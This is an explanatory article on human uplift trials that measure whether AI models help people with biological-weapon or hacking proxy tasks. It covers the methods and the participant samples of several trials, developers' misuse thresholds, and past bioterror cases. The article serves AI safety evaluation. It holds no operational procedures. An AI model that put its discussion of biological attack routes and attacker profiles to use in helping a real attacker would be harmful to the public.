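# Participant samples in human uplift trials for AI misuse, and whether they can stand for potential misusers

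## What a human uplift trial measures, and what it means to generalise from one

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task. Researchers recruit volunteers, give only some of them the model, and compare the two groups' results. Uplift is the gap between the groups, expressed as a difference or a ratio. Many trials concern ordinary work, such as programming or legal research. In trials about misuse, the task stands in for a harmful one. Volunteers without training might attempt laboratory techniques that a maker of biological weapons would also need, or try to break into practice computers set up by the researchers.

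Developers and governments increasingly use the results of human uplift trials to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who have experience running these trials. They discussed 16 studies, all but one of which were randomised controlled trials (RCTs). Seven of the studies dealt in some way with worst-case misuse by an attacker. Attackers do not enrol in such studies, so students, professionals and paid volunteers stand in for them. What a trial can show about misuse therefore depends on how well results from these participants apply to attackers.

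### Why evaluators began to test people

The cheapest way to test a model for dangerous abilities is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or problems that evaluators put to the model, without human participants, and usually score automatically. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists such automated tests as one of three main methods for judging misuse risk. The others are red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful output from the model, and human uplift trials.

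For a while, at least in biology, models scored below human experts on benchmarks, and companies could cite this as a reason to think the risk was low. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how that stopped working in early 2025, when OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score is harder to interpret than a low one, because benchmarks don't test whether a person can use the model's answers. Even when the model can answer correctly, a novice may not know what to ask, may be unable to tell a wrong reply from a right one, or may understand the reply and then fail at the lab work.

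Two trials from February 2026 show that a model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well people perform with its help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight groups of biology problems that could be solved at a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Yet the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were not using the models' full ability. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a physical laboratory over eight weeks, on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Access to AI models made no significant difference to how many people finished the core tasks.

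### A trial from question to result

In a hypothetical trial, an evaluator wants to know whether a new chatbot helps people without security training break into computers. She puts up posters at a university, and 200 adults who have never worked in computer security sign up. A program randomly assigns 100 of them to use the chatbot as well as the ordinary internet. The other 100 form the control arm, which has the internet but not the chatbot. Participants succeed if they retrieve a file hidden on identical practice machines within eight hours. The graders see each file with a participant number and don't know which arm it came from.

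At the end, 30 of the 100 people with the chatbot have succeeded, and 20 of the 100 in the control arm. The evaluator can state the uplift in two ways:

- Difference in success rates: 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points.
- Risk ratio: 30% ÷ 20% = 1.5.

The word "risk" comes from medicine, where researchers often count illnesses or deaths, but here it refers to the chance of success. A risk ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that people did worse with it.

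The two measures can give different impressions. If 3 people had succeeded with the chatbot and 2 without it, the risk ratio would still be 1.5, but the difference would be only one percentage point. Estimating how many more attackers might succeed requires either the difference or the ratio together with the control arm's success rate. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that 68.8% of participants with AI models completed a cell culture task, compared with 55.3% of the control arm. The difference was 13.5 percentage points and the risk ratio was 1.25, but the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

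Uplift is also measured relative to a control group, so it depends on what that group can use. The control arm in that trial could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums, but could not post questions or message anyone, and the researchers blocked AI tools on the network. A control arm with a helpful expert on call would have been a stronger baseline. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant used AI. They had eight hours to speed up a piece of machine-learning code, some with Anthropic's model Fable 5 and some with the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result after roughly 4.4 hours. This result measures uplift over an older model and doesn't show how either group would have done without one.

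*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes that people improve, and they may not. In the laboratory trial, 4 of 77 people with AI models succeeded on the main outcome, compared with 5 of 76 without them, a risk ratio of 0.79. With so few successes, the estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

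### Random assignment is not random sampling

Random assignment in the invented trial lets the evaluator attribute the gap to the chatbot. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) defines a randomised experiment as one where the researcher controls who gets which treatment, and where the assignment does not depend on any characteristic of the participants, observed or unobserved. Talent, patience and computer experience are therefore roughly balanced between the arms, as are traits that nobody measured. Chance can still produce a gap. With arms of 100, one as large as 30 against 20 would occur about one time in ten even if the chatbot had no effect. But the arms do not differ systematically, as they might if the volunteers had chosen their own and the keen programmers had all chosen the chatbot.

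Now consider who the 200 volunteers were. Suppose the posters hung in the engineering building, so that 160 of the volunteers had taken a programming course and 40 had not, and suppose the results broke down like this:

| | With the chatbot | Control arm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming course | 28 of 80 | 18 of 80 | 12.5 points |
| No programming course | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 points |
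| Everyone | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 10 points |

The comparison is fair in every row, and 10 points is a sound estimate of the average uplift for these volunteers. But that average depends on four-fifths of them having taken a programming course, a proportion that resulted from where the posters hung and that random assignment did not change. If the people the evaluator worries about have mostly never programmed, 10 points is far too high for them. Running the trial again with 20,000 volunteers from the same building would estimate the same average more precisely, but it would still be too high for those people.

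Random sampling, which means drawing participants by lot from the whole population the evaluator wants to know about, would fix the proportion. It determines who enters the study, while random assignment determines which participants get the model. *Rejective Sampling, Rerandomization and Regression Adjustment in Survey Experiments* (2021) treats the two as separate steps of an experiment, and most experiments include only one of them. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) calls a study with both steps one type of ideal, but adds that it is usually infeasible.

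Real trials give some reason to expect uneven effects like those in the table. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people hacking challenges of varying difficulty. On the easiest full attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background. The estimates were generally too uncertain to rule out chance. Taken at face value, though, they make skill a moderator, the term for a characteristic that changes the size of the uplift, and a trial with a different mix of novices and technical people would have produced a different average. (Here the less skilled gained more, the reverse of the invented case. It is hard to guess in advance which way a moderator will push.)

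### Kinds of validity

Methodologists use the word "validity" for several distinct things that can go right or wrong in a trial.

Random assignment protects internal validity, which is whether the trial measured the true effect for the people and conditions in it. A misuse trial loses some internal validity if people in the control arm secretly use a chatbot on their own phones, because this shrinks the gap between the arms. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional use of AI tools, and Hong and colleagues found that excluding them changed no conclusion.

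Construct validity is the degree to which a task and its score measure what they are meant to measure. A multiple-choice test about viruses has low construct validity if the evaluator wants to know who could produce a virus. Even a hands-on task covers only part of the threat. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and they caution that their results do not show whether participants could have set up a working laboratory themselves.

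External validity is whether a measured effect holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. For misuse, an uplift measured among undergraduates in Boston is externally valid only if a similar uplift would occur among the people who might attempt an attack. *Principles and Guidelines* makes internal validity a precondition, because there must first be a sound finding to generalise.

Ecological validity is how closely a study's conditions resemble those of real use. A paid volunteer on four-hour shifts in a stocked laboratory works under very different conditions from someone working alone and in secret. Evaluators sometimes confuse ecological validity with external validity, which is whether an effect carries over beyond the study. An effect found in an artificial setting can still carry over, and a realistic setting makes this easier to believe but does not guarantee it.

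External validity has several parts, and a trial can do well on one and badly on another. The programming-course example was about generalising across people; generalising across tasks is a separate problem. The 18 points that Aguirre and colleagues report for novices come from their easiest attack, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without AI. Similarly, one of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied.

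Settings also differ between trials. In the hacking study, refusals from the models slowed down half of the participants with AI access. The laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. A result from one set-up may therefore not hold in the other.

Of the differences between a trial and the situations it is generalised to, those due to time grow fastest. By METR's count, companies launched four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and found several consequential errors by the mid-2025 models that 2026 models no longer make. The trial's result may have been correct for the summer of 2025 but too low for any date since. Users also change as they get more practice with chatbots.

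### A target population that nobody can sample

The target population is the group that a conclusion is about. For a misuse trial, this is the people who might try to misuse an AI model. *What does it mean to be "representative"?* (2022) counts a sample as representative when its results generalise to the target population, and says researchers must first define that population clearly. According to *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (2026), the usual method is to build a sample that matches the target population's make-up, if possible by drawing it at random.

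Most uplift trials use a convenience sample, meaning participants whom the researchers chose because they were easy to reach. Such samples are common in experiments of every sort, and often the only reason for using one is money. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, for example, studied AI in legal work and recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. A larger budget would have solved that problem, but misuse trials cannot recruit real attackers at any budget. They rely instead on proxy participants, volunteers who stand in for the attackers but whose motives and constraints differ systematically from theirs.

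Misusers are hidden, so there is no register from which to draw names and little basis for saying what a representative sample would look like. A person planning an attack has good reason to avoid a study that logs each keystroke, and researchers could hardly give that person an unfiltered model and a laboratory. The most dangerous misusers are also probably very rare. If one adult in a million would seriously attempt a biological attack, even a perfectly random sample of 1,000 adults would contain no such person 999 times out of 1,000. Statistical methods can adjust a result from one population to another, but only if researchers know how the two differ.

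Results from proxy participants may still hold for potential misusers. If a model raised everyone's chance of success by the same amount, a trial on engineering students would measure the same uplift as a trial on terrorists. The mismatch distorts the result only through traits that change the uplift and are more common in one group than in the other, as programming experience was in the invented trial. The objection that students are not terrorists is true, but it does little to show that a result is wrong until someone can name the differences that matter and whether each one raises or lowers the measured uplift.

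## Who takes part in misuse uplift trials

Participants in a misuse trial are selected at several stages, and each stage changes whom the final uplift figure describes. Researchers advertise only in some places and turn some applicants away. Some people they would accept decline because they don't like the terms, and some who start the trial drop out.

### From advertisement to analysis

The eight-week laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 is a good one to examine in full because it is the largest and longest of its kind and they published its participants' characteristics in detail. Active Site, the research nonprofit behind the trial, also published a summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which adds the success rates for each task.

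Hong and colleagues recruited in greater Boston, using notices at local universities and on social media, recruitment platforms, and community events. These channels reach students more easily than they reach electricians, and anyone who could not get to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, every weekday had no reason to reply. This first stage of selection probably excludes more people than any later stage, but it does not appear in the data because nobody counts the people who never reply.

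To qualify, the student must be at least 18 and read English well enough to follow technical and safety instructions. She must also be a novice, which the trial defines as having at most two weeks of hands-on experience with growing mammalian cells, cloning DNA or running qPCR, a technique for measuring how much of a genetic sequence is present. This limit excludes laboratory technicians and most doctoral students in biology, but the student qualifies because she spent her two years of biology in lectures.

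Participants also had to be free for 156 hours of daytime sessions. The trial ran five days a week from 26 June to 22 August, and each participant had 39 four-hour sessions, in the morning or in the afternoon. An undergraduate on summer break can manage that, but most people with a full-time daytime job can't, however interested they are in biology. The timetable therefore strongly affects the age and occupation of the sample.

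Participants gave written consent and could leave at any point without penalty, keeping their pay for the hours they had worked. They earned an hourly wage plus a bonus for completing the protocol (Hong and colleagues do not give the amounts). They had to accept biosafety training, laboratory rules, and software that tracked what they did on the study's computers. They also had to accept random assignment, which excluded anyone who would take part only with a chatbot. Someone with a plan to hide would probably object to these terms, though few students would.

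Hong and colleagues aimed for 160 people and enrolled 153. Everyone had a four-hour introduction to using AI models. An independent statistician then assigned them in a single batch, 76 to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus AI models.

Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates. The average age was 24 in the control arm and 23 in the other, and slightly more than half were women. Half came from a biological field and about a third from another area of science, engineering or mathematics. Nobody reported a doctorate. On a 30-point questionnaire about laboratory experience, the two arms averaged 4.4 and 5.0, and about half of those points came from having used pipettes. Most participants were therefore new to laboratory work but not to science, although the word "novice" can easily suggest both.

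Hong and colleagues required students to attend 35 of 39 sessions, and a session counted only if the student stayed for at least 90% of it. Students who finished all five tasks early also satisfied the rule. In total, 128 people met it, 64 in each arm. Two people in the AI arm left the trial within 48 hours, before opening the tools.

Participants filled in the background questionnaires only in the fifth session, so the researchers know least about the people who left first. All five participants with no recorded education level were among the 25 who fell short of the attendance rule. On the traits that Hong and colleagues did record, though, the 128 who met the rule look much like all 153, with the same average age and a share of women that differs by about one percentage point. Attrition had little visible effect on the make-up of this sample, which the posters, eligibility rules and timetable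 had already shaped before randomisation.

The choice of whom to include in the analysis is a further form of selection. The main analysis kept all 153 people in their assigned arms, including those who left, to preserve the balance created by random assignment. A supporting analysis counted only the 128 who met the attendance rule. For most outcomes the choice made no material difference, but for cell culture it did. Among all participants, the AI arm's success rate was 13.5 points higher, which fell just short of statistical significance. Among the regular attenders, 79.7% of the AI arm and 62.5% of the control arm succeeded, a statistically significant difference. This larger gap applies to people who come to a laboratory almost every weekday for eight weeks.

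The headline result depends on only nine successes. To succeed on the main outcome, a participant had to complete three core tasks: cell culture, DNA cloning and the production of a harmless virus. Of the people who replied to an advertisement, qualified, consented and stayed, four in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) did so.

Active Site reports that the AI arm did somewhat better at pipetting (82% against 78%), producing the virus (18% against 12%) and measuring RNA (10% against 7%), but slightly worse at cloning (16% against 18%). Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, is compatible with a modest benefit or with none.

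### Employees as stand-ins

Recruiting outside participants for eight weeks is expensive, so several trials have relied on the organizers' own employees, who are the easiest people to reach.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) drew all ten of its participants from employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The study counted employees as novices only if they had no experience of laboratory biology. Five people had the internet and ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Each worked alone to try to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of the hormone insulin. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

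On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, the counts were four and three. A chemical test confirmed the product for three people with ChatGPT and two without it. A specialist helped anyone in either arm who got stuck, so the control arm's success is weak evidence of what novices could do with the internet alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the work as a pilot. The results lean towards uplift, but a different outcome for one person would change them considerably.

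They think a representative sample is "probably impossible", and they expect most future trials to use college students, who are likely to be motivated already and to know something about AI. They say pay could imitate a malicious actor's motivation, but could also attract people who come for the money and approach the task in a skewed way. They recommend that researchers record each participant's demographics as fully as ethics rules allow. They report little about their own ten participants beyond their employer and lack of laboratory experience, and do not mention pay.

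Staff also did much of the work in the study by Zhang and colleagues, a project of the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its 57 participants formed two very different groups, but all described themselves as biology novices, with little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

Of the 57 participants, ten had mostly non-scientific backgrounds, with degrees in subjects such as English, film, sociology and creative writing. The study calls this group "non-STEM", although one member was studying for a computer science degree. Most of the ten were in-person staff paid $28 an hour, with no reward for correct answers. For two months they worked through written and multiple-choice biology questions, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks without. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They earned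 $50 an hour, and each typically did one long coding task, either with AI models or without. Some people in both groups had previously evaluated language models or worked on writing prompts for them, which is not typical of the general public.

By Zhang and colleagues' task counts, the ten people in the written-task group made roughly 390 task attempts, while the 47 programmers made about 60. The total of 57 participants therefore overstates how many people produced most of the data. Having each person work under both conditions removes differences in talent between the arms, but it doesn't make a sample of ten people more varied.

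The headline figure also needs some care. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but they give the confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, as the interval for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They put accuracy at about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it:

- Ratio of accuracies: 17% ÷ 5% = 3.4.
- Odds ratio: (17 ÷ 83) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) ≈ 3.9, close to the published 4.16 given the rounding.

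So it is safer to read the result as "4.16 times the odds of a correct answer". People with AI were right a bit more than three times as often, which is still a large effect. It appeared on seven of the eight sets of problems. The exception was a long virology task for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. On that task the control arm scored slightly higher (0.582 against 0.534), but the difference was within chance.

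*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori et al., 2024) describes a hacking study with 62 Meta employees who volunteered, half of them cybersecurity experts and half novices. Each person attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a similar one with the internet and Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Access to the model did not significantly change how much of an attack people completed. Because everyone used the model second, practice on the first challenge could only have made the model look more helpful.

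The later hacking trial by Aguirre and colleagues found larger gains for novices, but it is hard to compare with Meta's because the participants, tasks and models all differed. Any of these could explain a difference in results.

### Plans on paper

Researchers asked participants to write plans before any trial put novices in a laboratory. Written plans are cheap and safe to collect, and an expert can take part in an afternoon or a few days, so the planning trials include experts, whom the laboratory trials do not.

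*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND study in which participants played attackers. The main comparison involved 36 people, a mixture of experts, students and novices, in teams of three. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Specialists then scored each team's plan. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one model scored slightly lower and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was significant. The teams used public versions of the models, which often refused to help. Each team produced one plan, so the comparison is between twelve plans rather than 36 independent results.

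*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (Patwardhan et al., 2024), an OpenAI study, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some university biology. People within each group were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4. The experts given GPT-4 used a research-only version with weaker safeguards. Participants wrote answers to questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. On a similar scale for completeness, the differences were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant.

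Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their results are of historical interest, but their choice of participants is still instructive. Patwardhan and colleagues treated experts and students as separate populations and reported a result for each, because a single average over all 100 people would have matched neither group. Readers can therefore use the expert result to consider trained biologists and the student result to consider amateurs.

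Anthropic has since published planning trials in its system cards, the documents that accompany each new model. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes a trial in which a few dozen people at most, in groups of about eight to ten, drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues note that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put that model under stricter safeguards.

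Later cards report on experts. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), participants with doctoral-level training scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 64% of the available points and the control group scored 37%, but the judges considered none of the plans fully viable.

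The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, covers laboratory work by novices in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Hong and colleagues grouped this work with the Los Alamos pilot and work by Anthropic in their review of earlier hands-on studies. They described such studies as rare and either very small (ten participants or fewer) or short.

The table sets the main trials side by side.

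| Trial | Who took part | Task | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices from greater Boston, 81% undergraduates; hourly pay and a bonus | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it completed the core tasks |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience; pay not stated | Laboratory work over three days | First attempt: 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without; after two attempts: 4 of 5 and 3 of 5 |
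| Zhang and colleagues | 10 people, mostly staff, at $28 an hour; 47 people who could program, at $50 an hour | Biology problems at a computer, up to 13 hours each | Accuracy about 17% with AI and 5% without; odds ratio 4.16 |
| Mouton, Lucas and Guest | 36 experts, students and novices in teams | Written attack plans | No significant difference |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Written answers about stages of a biological threat | Accuracy up 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, out of 10; not significant |
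| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Groups of about 8 to 10 | Written acquisition plan | 2.53 times the control group's score |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | People with doctoral-level training | Written virology task | 1.97 times the control group's score |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Biologists with doctorates | Written plan for a catastrophic scenario | 0.64 of the available score with AI, 0.37 without |
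| Grattafiori and colleagues | 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts | Hacking challenges | No significant difference |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technically trained people | Hacking challenges of varying difficulty | Easiest full attack: up 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants; mostly within chance |

In the table's biology trials, only novices did laboratory work, while experts only wrote plans and answers. Patwardhan and colleagues gave experts and students the same written task, so their trial allows a comparison between the two groups, but no trial in the table compares them in a laboratory. When experts writing plans show more uplift than novices handling cells, the difference could therefore come from the people, the task or both. Active Site names doctoral students as one group that researchers could study using its laboratory method.

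The range of people is also narrow, and the label "novice" hides differences among them. It refers to a Boston undergraduate in one row, a weapons laboratory's employee in another, and a film graduate who answers biology questions as part of a job in a third. They all lack laboratory training but otherwise have little in common. Different results in two trials of "novices" may therefore reflect differences between the participants.

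### Why researchers settle for proxies

In the interview study by Paskov and colleagues, researchers who run uplift trials describe how they recruit participants. Between July and August 2025, the team contacted 53 people with relevant experience and interviewed 16 of them for 30 to 70 minutes each. They started with researchers who had published a trial and with AI companies whose system cards mentioned one, then asked each interviewee to suggest others.

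They acknowledge that their own sample is a convenience sample. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked for institutions in the United States, and 13 were men. Six were at universities and seven at independent research institutes. Only one worked for an AI company, despite several attempts to reach more. "The AI uplift world, it's still kind of small," one interviewee remarked. Two of the paper's own authors also worked on the Boston laboratory trial, and another co-wrote RAND's 2024 study. They therefore know the difficulties from experience, but also have some stake in how readers judge such trials.

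The interviews covered 16 studies, of which nine had been published and four were under review. Sample sizes ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. Researchers recruited mainly by convenience, through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches to suitable people.

The figure of 110 is not a reliable guide to the typical size of a misuse trial, because only seven of the 16 studies concerned misuse. The 16 also include work on medicine, software engineering and the social sciences. The samples in the table above range from about ten to 157 participants, far fewer than in the largest studies of ordinary work, where the people researchers want to study are happy to sign up.

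Paskov and colleagues say that researchers use proxies because some specialists cost too much and real attackers cannot be recruited. They also argue that the quality of a proxy depends on the study design, the incentives and how researchers present the task, as well as on who the person is. The Boston trial paid a bonus for completing the protocol, while the Scale AI study paid most of its written-task group by the hour, whether or not their answers were right. The same undergraduate might work quite differently under those two arrangements, and so be a better stand-in for a determined attacker in one than in the other. Zhang and colleagues chose hourly pay for the Scale AI study because people with nothing to gain from a high score have little reason to cheat by using a chatbot in the control condition. Paying for results makes participants' motivation more realistic, but it also makes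 cheating in the control group harder to prevent.

Researchers also accept less representative samples for practical reasons. Several of the people interviewed preferred smaller, more carefully chosen samples, because similar participants give less noisy results and committed ones are less likely to drop out. The Boston trial, for example, required participants to be free for the whole summer. This probably helped keep 84% of them above the attendance threshold, but it is also one reason so many of them were undergraduates.

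Who takes part matters more in misuse trials than in trials on most other subjects. A company testing whether a chatbot speeds up its customer service cares about the average employee. Decisions about misuse often depend on rare or hostile behaviour, and an average over cooperative volunteers may be a poor guide to that. Paskov and colleagues warn that readers will extrapolate too confidently if researchers do not state the limits of their recruitment.

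One proposed partial remedy for recruitment problems is to use the staged release of a product as a natural experiment, comparing people who already have a new model with people still waiting for it. Researchers don't need to recruit participants, because the comparison covers the product's actual users. This is a good way to study office work, but it is harder to apply to misuse. A staged release would reach some misusers, but researchers would have to observe how well their attacks went to measure any uplift.

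Another suggestion is to use AI agents as participants, at least in pilot studies, where they can cheaply reveal a badly designed task. They are less convincing as substitutes for attackers, because researchers would need to know how attackers behave to check whether the agents imitate them well. Paskov and colleagues recommend agents only as a complement to human participants. They also propose statistical adjustment after the trial, which can correct for an unrepresentative sample if researchers have measured the relevant traits.

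### What developers leave out

Adjustment and comparison both depend on knowing who took part, but published accounts often don't give enough detail. Of the 16 studies in the interviews, three will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. Others are described only in a few paragraphs of a model's documentation. One interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues that these documents make it "very difficult to know what was actually done", including whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice test or drew up a plan.

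Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as a case where safety concerns led a developer to omit important details of its methods. The 2.53-fold result for acquisition plans also comes from that card. It is hard to compare with the roughly threefold gain in accuracy in the Scale AI study or the 1.4-fold estimate from Boston, because the participants and tasks differed. Without a full description of the participants, readers can't tell how much of the difference between these results is due to who took part.

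Security is a good reason to withhold detailed task materials or the best answers, which could help an attacker. It is much harder to see how the participants' ages, degrees, or recruitment platform would help. Paskov and colleagues report a proposal for tiered access, in which developers publish enough for readers to interpret a result and share sensitive material only with vetted reviewers. One interviewee also pointed to contracts that guarantee outside researchers the right to publish, though whether a research group can get these terms depends on how much it needs the developer's cooperation.

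The Boston trial shows that researchers can describe their sample in detail even when the subject is sensitive. Hong and colleagues published the age, sex, education, field of study and laboratory experience of the participants in each arm, both for everyone who started and for those who met the attendance rule. An advisory board that included biosecurity, virology and national security experts had assessed the risks and authorised publication.

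## Who potential misusers are, and how little is known about them

Nobody can describe the people who might misuse an AI model the way Hong and colleagues described their Boston participants. Evaluators have to infer who these people are from three sources that describe rather different people: the definitions in developers' safety policies, a small number of past attacks, and the accounts that developers catch and ban.

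Governments probably know more about potential misusers than researchers do. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says governments have special knowledge of threat actors' plans and intentions, and lists threat actors among the main uncertainties in the subject. Most of this knowledge is presumably secret, so researchers recruit participants without it.

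### How developers define the misuser

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds for stronger safeguards. Most of the thresholds for biological weapons describe a kind of person or group that the model might help. These descriptions are the nearest thing to an official target population for a human uplift trial.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. The first concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The second concerns a "well-resourced team" that could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top universities.

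OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar division. Its "High" threshold covers models that help novices create known threats, and it defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Its "Critical" threshold covers models that help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or that can do the whole job without a human. A civil engineer fits Anthropic's example but probably doesn't fit OpenAI's definition, because the technical background has to be relevant.

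Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers instead to "low to medium resourced actors". The term doesn't specify their training, so it covers both a virologist with no money and a school-leaver with a modest budget.

| Threshold | Whom the model might help | A sample that would match |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Graduates from across science and engineering |
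| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | People with some training in biology or chemistry |
| Google, first uplift level | Low- to medium-resourced actors | People with any training, working on limited budgets |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | Funded teams that include recent PhDs |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert | Established specialists |

No single trial could represent the people in all five rows, and a trial can fail to represent even the row it seems to match. A technician with six months of practice has a basic relevant background by any ordinary reading of OpenAI's words, but would have had too much laboratory experience to join the Boston trial. So a null result among near-beginners doesn't settle whether a model helps the more experienced members of the group that OpenAI calls novices.

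The thresholds also do not cover a trained microbiologist who wants to make a known agent more quickly or reliably. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, repeats the novice and expert definitions and places "minor uplift" to experts in the lowest risk tier, so neither of the higher tiers describes this person. Anthropic's two thresholds leave much the same gap.

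The frameworks hardly describe who would misuse a model for hacking. OpenAI's High threshold concerns removing bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, and Google's threshold covers help with "high impact cyber attacks". OpenAI's governance framework comes closest to a description when it mentions "small organizations". The frameworks therefore give evaluators little guidance on whom to recruit for a hacking trial.

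Developers also revise the definitions. According to its policy's version history, Anthropic added a threshold about moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025 and revised its threshold about new weapons in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, although OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing thresholds on 1 September. A laboratory trial can take a year from recruitment to publication, and developers may redefine the population it was meant to represent in that time.

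### The few past attackers

The best-known group to attempt biological terrorism is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that tried to make and release botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s. The head of its biological work had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto University, and its leading chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry. The sect also had thousands of followers, its own buildings and a great deal of money, yet its biological attacks apparently made nobody ill. But in 1995 its members killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which they released on the Tokyo subway.

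The sender of the 2001 US anthrax letters seems to have been a very different attacker. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in American history came from an expert who used a known agent and needed no accomplices, the case that falls between the developers' thresholds.

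Other attackers were less skilled. In 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election, and 751 people fell ill. A nurse practitioner led the work. In 2013, a martial arts instructor from Mississippi and an actress from Texas, in separate cases, mailed letters containing the plant toxin ricin to President Obama and other public figures. Neither had much scientific training, and nobody was hurt.

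Systematic counts have found few biological attacks. W. Seth Carus, a biodefence researcher, tried to collect every case since 1900 in which someone illegally used, acquired, sought or threatened to use a biological agent. His *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (2001), finished before the anthrax letters, reports 180 cases, of which 134 were threats or hoaxes. The perpetrators obtained an agent in 33 cases and used it in 21, of which Carus classed 16 as crimes and five as terrorism. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, in *Bioterrorism* (2022), searched the Global Terrorism Database for 1970 to 2019 and found 33 attacks with biological agents, which caused nine deaths and 806 injuries. Most of the injuries came from the Oregon poisonings.

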